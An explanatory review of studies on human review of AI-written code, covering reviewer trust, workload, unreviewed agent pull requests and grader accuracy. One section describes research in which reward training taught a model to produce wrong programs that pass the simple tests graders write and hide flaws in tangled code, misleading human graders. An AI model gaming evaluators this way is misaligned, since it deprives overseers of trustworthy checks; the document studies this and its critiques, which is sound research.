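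The closest existing experiment is by Singh and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed changes, some of them incorrect, that were labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted more of the incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Because the experiment varied the label and not the real author, it tests how reviewers react to being told that AI wrote the code, not whether AI's mistakes look more plausible.

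### How reviewers treat code with an AI label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to see how a label changes the way people read code. Their 32 participants worked at 20 organisations in Europe and had an average of seven years' experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file.

People wrote all of the code. It came from versions of two open-source projects older than ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and the researchers added faults and maintainability problems to it. Some participants saw seven passages labelled as AI-generated, while others saw the same passages without a label. The label named a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted the labelled passages.

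The researchers measured fixations, moments when the eye rests on one spot for more than a fifth of a second, and the jumps between them. Short jumps suggest that someone is reading line by line, and long jumps suggest skimming.

Participants spent longer fixating on labelled code, especially when it was complex. The label added about 15 seconds (60 percent) for one 25-line passage and about 5 seconds (33 percent) for a complicated six-line passage. It made little difference for passages that people could read quickly. The label did not change how far their eyes jumped between fixations, so by this measure they scanned the code equally thoroughly with or without it, although many said they had been more thorough with the labelled code.

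The study did not measure how many defects people found. The researchers had told participants that they would not assess their performance, and they did not check who noticed the added faults. The extra time may not have been due to suspicion. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt, some as a requirement to check the code against and others as an explanation of it. Reading the prompt takes time, and people who saw the passage without a label had no prompt to read. The highlighting may also have drawn participants' attention.

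Twelve participants said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected few logical errors from it and focused on readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less focused on the logic. A reviewer who mainly checks readability could spend longer on the code and still miss that it gives the wrong result.

According to Khojah and colleagues, reviewers in an earlier eye-tracking study (Bertram and colleagues, 2020) instead shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when they believed that a machine had written the change. The jumps between fixations were again about the same length. Participants in the 2026 study had no tests to look at, so they could not have reacted this way. Relying on the tests works well if they are good, but it won't reveal a defect that they don't cover, such as the missing cent.

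People who use AI every day may hardly react to a label on AI-written code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four short pieces of code, three of which contained seeded defects. Nearly 98 percent of the engineers used AI to write code. A sentence in the description stated whether the author had used AI. It had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or how many comments they left, though some may have overlooked it. The researchers began to require at least one comment after some engineers left none even on defective code. They did not analyse how many of the seeded defects the engineers found.

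Surveys suggest that practitioners are much more suspicious than this. Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 53% | 16% |
| Would block a change if they could not verify part of it in time | 19% | 44% |
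| Would approve such a change and record the doubt | 20% | 6% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour usually persuade them to approve | 41% | 24% |
| Reasoning through the critical cases themselves usually does | 29% | 55% |

Spinellis's worry is common among these reviewers. Of the 158 who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 29 percent mentioned code that looks right but is wrong, and about 40 percent mentioned the AI's lack of knowledge about the project.

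These answers describe what people believe they do. The survey also asked each question about human-written changes right before the matching one about AI, which may have encouraged people to exaggerate the contrast. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) has a similar weakness. It asked reviewers how willing they were to accept, without asking for more explanation, changes that had passed automated checks. For changes meant to reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 146 people rated the AI's version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. The researchers treat such gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship, partly because the question about AI always came second.

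### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves and to check less oneself. Spinellis describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person accepts a wrong suggestion, as a reviewer would by approving the payment function. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something the system failed to deal with, such as a missing test.

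Studies of labels show little sign of this bias in reviewers. When reviewers know that AI wrote the code, they say they trust it less, and they look at it for at least as long. The main exception is the shift from code to tests that Bertram and colleagues saw. Knowing that AI wrote the code may even help. Tang and colleagues found in a laboratory study of 28 students (also summarised by Rahman, Alam and colleagues) that telling students a language model had written the code led to more checking of some kinds and better performance on some measures.

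A reviewer who distrusts AI in general can still show automation bias, though, by accepting a particular function because it looks right. Spending more time on each line may also do little to prevent errors of omission, because a missing check isn't on any of those lines. Suspicion doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate, either. Blocking twice as many AI-written changes would stop some defects, but it would also hold up correct code unless reviewers can tell defective changes from correct ones.

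The bias may be stronger in the person who asked for the code than in a colleague who reviews it later. Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some use an AI assistant. According to Rahman, Alam and colleagues, those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. If the person who requests a change is also its only reviewer, no colleague who might be more skeptical checks it.

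## How review changed as AI wrote more code

In the experiments on labels, each person reviewed only a few short pieces of code. At work, reviewers also have a queue of changes waiting. When coding tools let their colleagues write twice as much code, reviewers have to spend more hours reviewing, keep people waiting longer, read faster or let some changes through unread. Only the last two directly lower the share of defects that review catches.

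### What gives way when code arrives too fast

Suppose a team spends ten hours a day on review and reads 200 lines an hour. That covers all 2,000 lines its developers write each day. The code has ten defects per thousand lines and reviewers find 60 percent of them, so they find 12 a day and miss 8. Then the developers start using a coding agent and write 4,000 lines a day, with as many defects per line as before. The table shows four ways the team could respond, assuming that reviewers find 40 percent of defects when they read twice as fast.

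| Response | Defects found per day | Defects missed per day | Share found in merged code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let changes wait | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Double the hours spent on review | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| Read twice as fast | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| Merge half of the changes unread | 12 | 28 | 30% |

If changes wait for review, the other 20 defects a day stay in unmerged code, where they do no harm. But the queue grows by 2,000 lines a day, and after 20 working days a new change has to wait another 20 for review. A team can get through a busy month this way, but if the increase is permanent, it eventually has to write less code, find more hours for review or accept weaker review.

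If the amount of code doubles and a team doubles its review hours to match, it still detects 60 percent of defects but misses twice as many as before. A team can therefore ship more defects even if its reviewers are as effective as they were.

### Longer reviews and more revisions

The broadest evidence from companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which analysed about 300 million work events, including code changes, task records and calendar entries, from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work.

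The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted a tool with changes over the same months at firms that had not. If commits rose by 25 percent in the first group and 5 percent in the second, they would attribute roughly 20 percentage points of the rise to the tool. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the timing depended partly on how long each firm took over security checks, legal approval and pilots. But a firm planning a burst of development might hurry those steps, which would make the tools look more effective than they are.

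Agents increased the number of lines added by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. Coding assistants, which suggest code or answer questions while a developer works, increased them by 12, 9 and 5 percent, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant.

Despite this extra code, the number of completed tasks did not rise significantly after firms adopted agents, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Tasks did not seem to get bigger either. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code written and tasks completed to a bottleneck in review. After adoption, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

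This doesn't look like rubber-stamping, but reviewers weren't necessarily catching a larger share of the defects, because closer reading and worse drafts would both produce these three signs. Suppose reviewers used to find two of the four defects in a typical change and now find three. Their share has risen only if a typical change now contains fewer than six defects.

| | Before | After, if reviewers read more closely | After, if drafts are worse |
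|---|---|---|---|
| Defects in the draft | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Defects found | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Defects missed | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 75% | 50% |

The number of comments would rise either way, but the merged code would be better in one case and worse in the other. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to know how many defects remained after review. Jellyfish wrote about an earlier version of the study, covering 500 companies, that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. That would count against worse drafts as the whole explanation, but it is a brief remark by a company with an interest in the subject.

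Longer reviews are ambiguous too, since a change can spend most of its time in review waiting for someone to open it. Extra rounds of review are also ambiguous, because the reviewers may have been more demanding or the code may have needed more fixing. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

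### Code that is written but not released

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026 in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers from the week of adoption would have made a less reliable comparison, because many of them may have been using AI privately.

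Agents that work alongside the developer led to 741 percent more lines of code, but only 65 percent more pull requests and 20 percent more releases, the packaged versions that developers publish for users. Even developers who had adopted every generation of tools, including agents that work unattended, published only about 30 percent more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Its key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so extra frames are useless without wheels. At higher values, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

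For a single stage, if *A* is the amount of code arriving from AI, *H* is human effort and both have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. The equal weights are only for illustration. The table holds human effort constant at 1.

| Code arriving from AI | Output, elasticity 0.25 | Output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
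| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 3.16 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | Unlimited |

Doubling the amount of code raises the stage's output by 21 percent, and no amount of code can raise it by more than 26 percent. At this elasticity, a much larger increase requires more human effort or more productive human effort.

Demirer and colleagues chose the elasticity that best fits the drop from lines to releases, so the estimate summarises that drop and isn't separate evidence that scarce review caused it. People also have to plan, test and publish a release, and many projects on GitHub were never meant to have one. Demirer and colleagues disclose that two of the three are paid research consultants for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools.

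Still, the results suggest that growth in the amount of code written does not necessarily mean growth in the defects that reach users. Much of the extra code may be experiments or unfinished projects that are never released, and their defects do users about as little harm as those caught in review.

### Whether anyone reviews the code

Review in open-source projects appears less careful. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected pull requests from 2,860 GitHub repositories that contained work by both agents and people. They found that 50.2 percent of the agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9 percent of those by people.

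A careful reviewer who finds no problems may approve a pull request without commenting, so a lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody read it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also looked at who took part in reviewing merged changes. The table gives the average across projects.

| Who reviewed the change | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| No person | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who submitted it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
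| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The rate of independent review for agents' changes depends on how the second row is interpreted. When an agent writes the code, the person who submits it also gave the agent its task. If that person counts as the author, someone independent reviewed 25.4 percent of agents' changes and 48 percent of people's. If the agent counts as the author, that person is an independent reviewer, and the figure for agents' changes rises to 65.5 percent.

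Someone reviewing code that an AI wrote to their instructions is probably better at finding defects than an author reviewing their own code, but worse than an independent reviewer. They didn't write the code, so they may notice a mistake they would have missed in their own. But if their instructions left out a rule, such as who may close an account, they are likely to overlook the same rule when they review the result.

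In mid-2025, people merged more than half of the agents' changes without any human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12 percent, slightly below the share for people's changes, which held steady at about 14 percent. The median time to merge also rose, from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours for the agents' changes and from about five hours to eight for people's changes.

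Teams also seem to choose which changes to merge without review. In projects that merged some changes unreviewed, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests skipped review, compared with 41 percent of those that reorganised code and 25 percent of bug fixes. If the unreviewed changes are the safer ones, the loss is smaller than in the earlier example, where the team skipped review for half of its changes at random.

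*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that 90.6 percent of agents' pull requests had no recorded review comments, but the number of comments varied widely by tool. Pull requests by GitHub's Copilot averaged about 2.6 comments from people and bots, compared with 0.07 for those by OpenAI's Codex. Reviewers are unlikely to have read Copilot's code that much more carefully. Developers may have read Codex's code in another tool before opening the pull request, and GitHub would have no record of that.

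*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which counts automated reviewers as well as people, reports that 71 percent of agents' pull requests received some review, a slightly higher share than for people's pull requests. But in 58 percent of the reviewed ones, only other agents took part. These figures imply that a person visibly took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the agents' pull requests. About a quarter of people's comments told an agent what to do next.

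### How closely reviewers read

A company can review every change and still catch fewer defects if people give each one less attention. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

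After ten months, the company was close to its target, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. A larger share of human reviews were approvals without comments. Automated tools were soon reviewing more changes than people did. The company was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on its use, so its reviewers may be under more strain than those at most firms.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked for the same kind of change in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that auditors test whether researchers at AI companies understand the code the companies' AI systems write, and the team wanted to know whether human attention to code was already declining. They compared pull requests merged at 224 organisations in the first quarter of 2024, before their methods detected any AI authorship,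 with those merged between late 2025 and June 2026.

People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes with no sign of AI use, the same share as in 2024. The median gap in review rate between these changes and those with signs of AI use was about 8 percentage points, but it disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. The share reviewed fell mainly for "fleet operators" (accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter), from about 50 percent to under 30. Some of that drop came from a change in which repositories were active.

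By June 2026, human reviewers left 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had left on changes in early 2024, and 46 percent as many on changes with no sign of AI use. The decline in the second group suggests that reviewers weren't just reacting to AI-written code, although some of those changes probably contained AI-written code that the researchers couldn't detect.

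Reviewers may have written more comments overall despite the decline. The median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code than in early 2024 (2.8 times as much). If all the reviewed code grew that much while comments per line halved, the total number of comments would have risen by about 40 percent. Reviewers may have been working harder than before while giving each line less attention. Comments per thousand lines also fall when the added code has less in it to criticise, as does the Cisco study's main measure.

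### Whether experience with agents makes reviewers careless

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether individual reviewers become less careful as they get used to agents. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents, and split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later period. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier period to 36.8 percent in the later one. Inline comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

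The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think that changes were waiting longer in the queue and then getting a shorter look.

Yu and colleagues prefer this explanation to the idea that reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more. They argue that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more often but keep inspecting just as closely. However, they measured inspection by counting comments, and a careful reviewer has less to comment on when the code is better. The agents received updates during the seven-month study, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. Reviewers may also have learned to give clearer instructions at the start and so needed fewer comments later.

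In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) studied 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived and, for comparison, 228 developers in repositories where agents were not active. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. Awan concludes that the decline reflects a wider trend rather than the adoption of agents.

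This weakens the case that working with agents makes reviewers careless. AI could still be a cause in other ways, because developers in the comparison repositories could have used it to write code that they submitted as their own, or been busier at their day jobs because of it. Reviewers who read less closely will miss more defects, whatever the reason.

Yu and colleagues found that, in the repositories they studied, the approval rate for people's pull requests fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June, while the rate for agents' pull requests rose. One possible reason is that developers had started giving routine changes to agents, leaving people with harder ones that reviewers question more. If so, the January and June rates for people's pull requests are not a fair comparison.

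These results are consistent with the finding that more of the agents' changes now get some review, because each review can get shallower as more changes are reviewed. The overall detection rate depends on which effect is larger. For example, a team that reviews half of its changes and finds 60 percent of the defects in them detects 30 percent of all defects. If it later reviews 90 percent of its changes but finds only 40 percent of the defects in them, its overall rate rises to 36 percent.

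### Whether changes are getting larger

Evidence from companies mostly supports the view that AI makes code changes larger, which many accounts of the strain on reviewers assume. In a study by He and colleagues, the added pull requests were larger and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes. At the firms in Chen and Stratton's study, agents increased lines of code by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent, so the average pull request would have grown by about 6 percent.

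That is a small increase, but the same calculation gives a much larger one for the developers Demirer and colleagues studied. Their lines of code rose to 8.4 times the earlier level and their pull requests to 1.65 times, which would make each pull request about five times as large. But developers can add code to their own projects on GitHub without opening a pull request, so many of those lines may never have been submitted for review.

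Agarwal and colleagues found that studies of agents in open-source projects disagree on whether agents make larger or smaller changes than people. Many of these studies draw on the same collection of pull requests but include different agents and repositories. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people in popular Python repositories. The two groups differed in several ways, but most of the differences were small in practice.

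A sample of merged changes may leave out the largest ones. Farrag cites two studies in which larger changes by agents were less likely to be merged. A reviewer may have spent an hour on a huge change before rejecting it, and a study of merged code would miss that work.

Findings from companies and open-source projects may also differ because they compare different things. Suppose a developer used to submit changes of 100 lines. With AI, the developer submits features of 200 lines and has an agent open separate pull requests of 50 lines for small chores. A company that compares the developer's own changes before and after AI will correctly find that they doubled in size, while a study that compares the agent's pull requests with the developer's will correctly find that the agent's are smaller.

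Reviewers can be overloaded even if individual changes don't get larger. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat while reviewers commented less. If the number of changes doubles and their size stays the same, a reviewer has twice as many lines to read and twice as many contexts to work out, even though each change may stay within the usual 400-line limit.

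### What reviewers say about the strain

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at Microsoft, most of them with heavy review loads, and a later survey of a random sample of people there who had recently commented on code. The survey received 2,590 usable responses, but only about 240 to 320 people answered each question about change over time, because the researchers split the questions between groups to keep the survey short.

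| Experience | Have it at least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Their review was less thorough than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Someone merged a change before they could review it | 15% | 19% | 14% |

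The last difference was not statistically significant, so reviewers at this company report more shallow reviews but not clearly more missed ones. Fifty-six percent said keeping up had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22 percent said it had become easier.

Fatigue was also common. Fifty-six percent agreed that review drained them more than before, against 24 percent who disagreed, and 53 percent said they had less patience and focus for it. One interviewee said he had lost the patience to read line by line. Another said that authors in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review."

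Survey respondents had to compare the present with a time before AI-assisted coding, which may have been years earlier. The 9 percent who responded may also have had stronger feelings about review than those who didn't. Nobody measured whether the tired reviewers missed more defects, and the laboratory experiments on attention don't settle the question.

The survey also gives some reason to doubt the gloomier accounts. Among reviewers, 47 percent said they received changes without the needed context less often than before, while 20 percent said more often. This may be because AI writes fuller descriptions. Awan found that pull request descriptions became 76.8 percent longer after agents arrived. Longer descriptions are not always more useful, however, and 49 percent of the Microsoft developers said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26 percent said less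 often.

Agarwal and colleagues found similar complaints in 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, which they used to build a theory of how AI affects review. In the theory, a heavier review load makes people read less closely, both directly and by reducing their motivation. Shallow reading then makes their later reviews worse, as Osmani also argued. Suspicion of AI, by contrast, makes people read more closely. The researchers present these as hypotheses to test, because the sources are people's opinions and include articles by companies that sell tools.

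### Whether more defects escape

If shallower review were letting many more defects through, developers should eventually have to revert or fix more of the code they merge. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that developers later reverted stayed flat, and so did fixes after merging. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues traced defects back to the changes that introduced them and found that agents' pull requests were no more likely than people's to introduce a defect, and perhaps slightly less likely.

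These are the most reassuring results in this literature, but people could still have been finding a smaller share of defects. AI may have written code with fewer defects, or automated reviewers may have caught what people missed. The follow-up was also too short for many defects to surface. The company's records end ten months after the announcement, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected data only until November 2025, when most of the agents had been available for less than a year.

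A flat defect rate also means more defects as the number of changes grows. If a company goes from merging 1,000 pull requests a month to 2,000 and its developers still reverse 2 percent of them, reversals rise from 20 a month to 40.

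## How accurately people grade code written by models

Reverts and later fixes reveal only the defects that somebody noticed, so researchers need programs with known defects to measure how often people approve wrong code. The two main experiments of this kind on model-written code date from 2024 and involved models far weaker than today's, so people might do better or worse with code from current models.

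### Choosing the correct program from a pair

People do fairly well when they only have to pick the better of two short programs. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave 18 software developers 660 pairs of Python programs, each with a correct program written by a person and a faulty one written by a model. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. The developers also judged pairs in which one program was faster or more secure than the other.

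The researchers scored a pair as half right if the developers reached no clear verdict. Undoing that adjustment gives three separate outcomes.

| Question | Right | No clear verdict | Wrong | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which program is correct? | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
| Which program is faster? | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
| Which program is more secure? | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% |

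The developers rarely chose the faulty program, but in almost a fifth of the pairs they could not decide which was correct. In nearly three-quarters of the security pairs, they judged the two programs equally secure, although a static analyser had found a vulnerability in one of them. No developer reported low confidence on any of the three questions.

A majority vote makes individual graders look better than they are. If each of three people is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

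chance that the majority is right = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three people are each right 75 percent of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right about 84 percent of the time, close to the reported 84.9 percent. If they tend to make the same mistakes, voting helps less, so each person's accuracy must be closer to the group's. A single developer was therefore probably right between 75 and 85 percent of the time.

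Judging a single program is harder than judging a pair. With a pair, the grader knows that exactly one program is wrong and can give both the same input to see where they differ. Style may also have helped the developers, because the correct program was always the human-written one.

### How training changed what graders approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether training a model on human rewards, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes its wrong answers harder to recognise. The researchers asked people to judge programs one at a time.

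The researchers used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small model, and programming puzzles with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. They first trained the model to imitate correct solutions, then trained it further with a reward. Graders judged programs from before and after the reward training on 250 puzzles, without knowing which version wrote each one.

Wen and colleagues hired 20 graders and kept 10 after a trial that screened out people who were careless or appeared to be using ChatGPT. The remaining graders were students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. They had ten minutes per program and could write their own tests and run the code.

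| | Before training with the reward | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Share of wrong programs that graders approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The graders became less accurate even though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. Nearly all of the extra errors were approvals of incorrect programs. The approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points and the error rate by 14.4, while the share of programs that were correct barely changed. If graders had also rejected many more correct programs, approvals would have risen less than errors.

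The way the study paid graders may have raised the number of false approvals in both rounds. Graders earned $9 for a correct verdict given with certainty, $1 for a wrong one given with certainty, and $2 for saying they were unsure. A grader who couldn't tell whether a program was correct would earn an average of $5 by guessing with certainty, compared with $2 for admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as not approving, so graders would probably have approved fewer wrong programs if the pay hadn't discouraged that answer.

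### Why the wrong programs became more convincing

The model's reward explains most of what happened. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on code to train a model to imitate the graders, so they ran a pilot study to see how the graders worked. The graders mostly relied on simple tests, writing an average of 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the puzzle's two simplest tests, defined as the two that the most programs from the starting model could pass.

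This reward is the same for a correct program and a wrong one that passes both simple tests. The invented figures below show how that can make graders less accurate. Each column describes 100 programs.

| | Before training | After training on two simple tests | After training on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | 38 | 55 |
| Wrong, but pass the simple tests | 15 | 52 | 15 |
| Fail the simple tests | 50 | 10 | 30 |
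| Share of wrong programs that pass the simple tests | 23% | 84% | 33% |

A grader who approves any program that passes the simple tests would approve 23 percent of the wrong programs before the model is trained on those tests and 84 percent afterward. The grader is just as careful in both cases, but the trained model writes far fewer programs whose defects are easy to find.

The real programs changed in a similar way. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a grader wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the grader's tests. Training did not include the graders' tests, so the model had learned to pass the kind of test that people write.

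The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching. For one puzzle, the starting model put its faulty logic in a clearly named function, where graders could easily find the mistake. The trained model wrote tangled loops and conditions that passed every test the graders tried. Its program passed only 27 percent of the puzzle's full set of tests, compared with 58 percent for the starting model's program. When people can't follow the logic, they have to depend on their tests, which the model had learned to pass. In Singh and colleagues' 2026 experiment, developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex, which fits this explanation.

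The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that graders look for first. In one puzzle, the program must decide whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to every customer in a queue. The starting model's program looked up the previous two customers' banknotes without checking that there were any previous customers, and graders easily spotted the mistake. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no mistake that obvious, and it passed all five tests that graders wrote.

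Wen and colleagues then trained a model with a reward for passing all of a puzzle's tests, and people graded its programs for 160 of the puzzles. More of the programs were correct, and false approvals rose much less than they had with the simple tests. Graders' confidence also matched their accuracy better. A program that passes two easy tests but fails the other 32 gets no reward under this scheme, so training doesn't favour it. The problem therefore came from the simple tests, which missed the same errors as the graders, and not from reinforcement learning in general.

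### How far to trust the result

The evidence that training increased errors is weak. Nine of the ten graders made more errors after training, but the p-value was 0.049, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. If training had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 20.

The reward also simulated human judgment. The researchers designed it to imitate the graders' tests, so it is not very surprising that the model learned to get past those tests. A reward learned from real verdicts could have had other effects. For example, if graders prefer clear code, it might have made the programs more readable instead of less.

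*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, gives the most detailed criticism. They examined the study's code and reran part of a companion experiment, in which a model answered questions about stories and argued for its answers. The training software had cut the stories so short that in about 88 percent of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model, which scored the answers, received none of the story text. Under those conditions, the model could hardly improve except by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and changed the instructions, training raised accuracy to more than 70 percent instead of teaching the model to exploit the reward.

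The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Chandna and colleagues found that the software cut short roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They suggest the token limit may have pushed the model towards dense code that is hard to read. But they would be somewhat surprised if these restrictions explained most of the effect on programming, and they do not dispute that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people. In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately chose flawed rewards to imitate people who lack the time to check everything. They also say that cutting long texts is common in such training.

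The model trained on all the tests suggests that the cuts were not the main cause. It probably had the same length limits, so if the limits were the main cause, its wrong programs should have been just as convincing. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human grading, so the figures for false approvals still depend on ten students.

They found that about 35 percent of the starting model's programs were correct, so a grader who rejected every program unread would have been wrong about 35 percent of the time. The students' error rate was only slightly lower than that before the model's training and clearly higher after it. Rejecting everything would still be useless as a reward, because it wouldn't distinguish good programs from bad ones.

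### Experienced reviewers with more time

Wen and colleagues' graders were students with ten minutes per program. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied experienced graders who had more time, the contractors whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each item. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4 percent.

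Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers knew which defects reviewers should find. Other contractors then wrote critiques of the altered code, as did ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. The researchers checked whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug.

Both models caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, though the paper gives the catch rates only in a chart. On code with inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80 percent of the time.

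McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the contractors' poor results, starting with the one they think mattered most:

- The contractors made fewer comments, and critiques that make more claims are more likely to include the bug.
- Many tasks required knowledge that the contractors lacked, for example of a particular Python library.
- Some of the bugs were simply very hard to spot.

Only the last of these is clearly a limit on what people can find. Better instructions might get contractors to write fuller reviews, and a company could match tasks to people who know the library. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely outperform the models they tested. But their contractors are more relevant to training than the best possible reviewers would be, because the contractors gave the rewards.

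The comparison between the models and the contractors was biased in both directions. The contractors who inserted the bugs were told to choose ones that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts, which made the task harder for the models. But CriticGPT had trained mostly on bugs inserted the same way, which gave it an advantage. Ordinary ChatGPT lacked that training and still caught many more bugs than the contractors did. Both models also raised many more false alarms and trivial complaints.

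Contractors wrote more thorough critiques when they started from CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted some of the comments and less often added their own. Raters preferred the assisted critiques to the unassisted ones 60.4 percent of the time. This comparison used bugs that a contractor had already caught in ordinary work, which are easier to find than the inserted ones. Assisted contractors raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone but more than unassisted people. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that invented bugs sometimes led contractors to make grading mistakes.

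McAleese and colleagues also looked at ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem and a person reviewed the answer with that report, the person lowered the rating substantially in 24 percent of cases. In a separate check without AI help, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating only 6 percent of the time. The gap may exaggerate how much the critic helped, since the 24 percent covers only answers where it had reported a problem. Most of the answers also weren't code. But the result shows that a second reviewer from the same pool finds few of the problems that the first one missed.

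The critics helped much less with hard competition problems. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder. An early critic model usually couldn't find the bugs either, and it made no significant difference to their accuracy.

### When graders agree with each other

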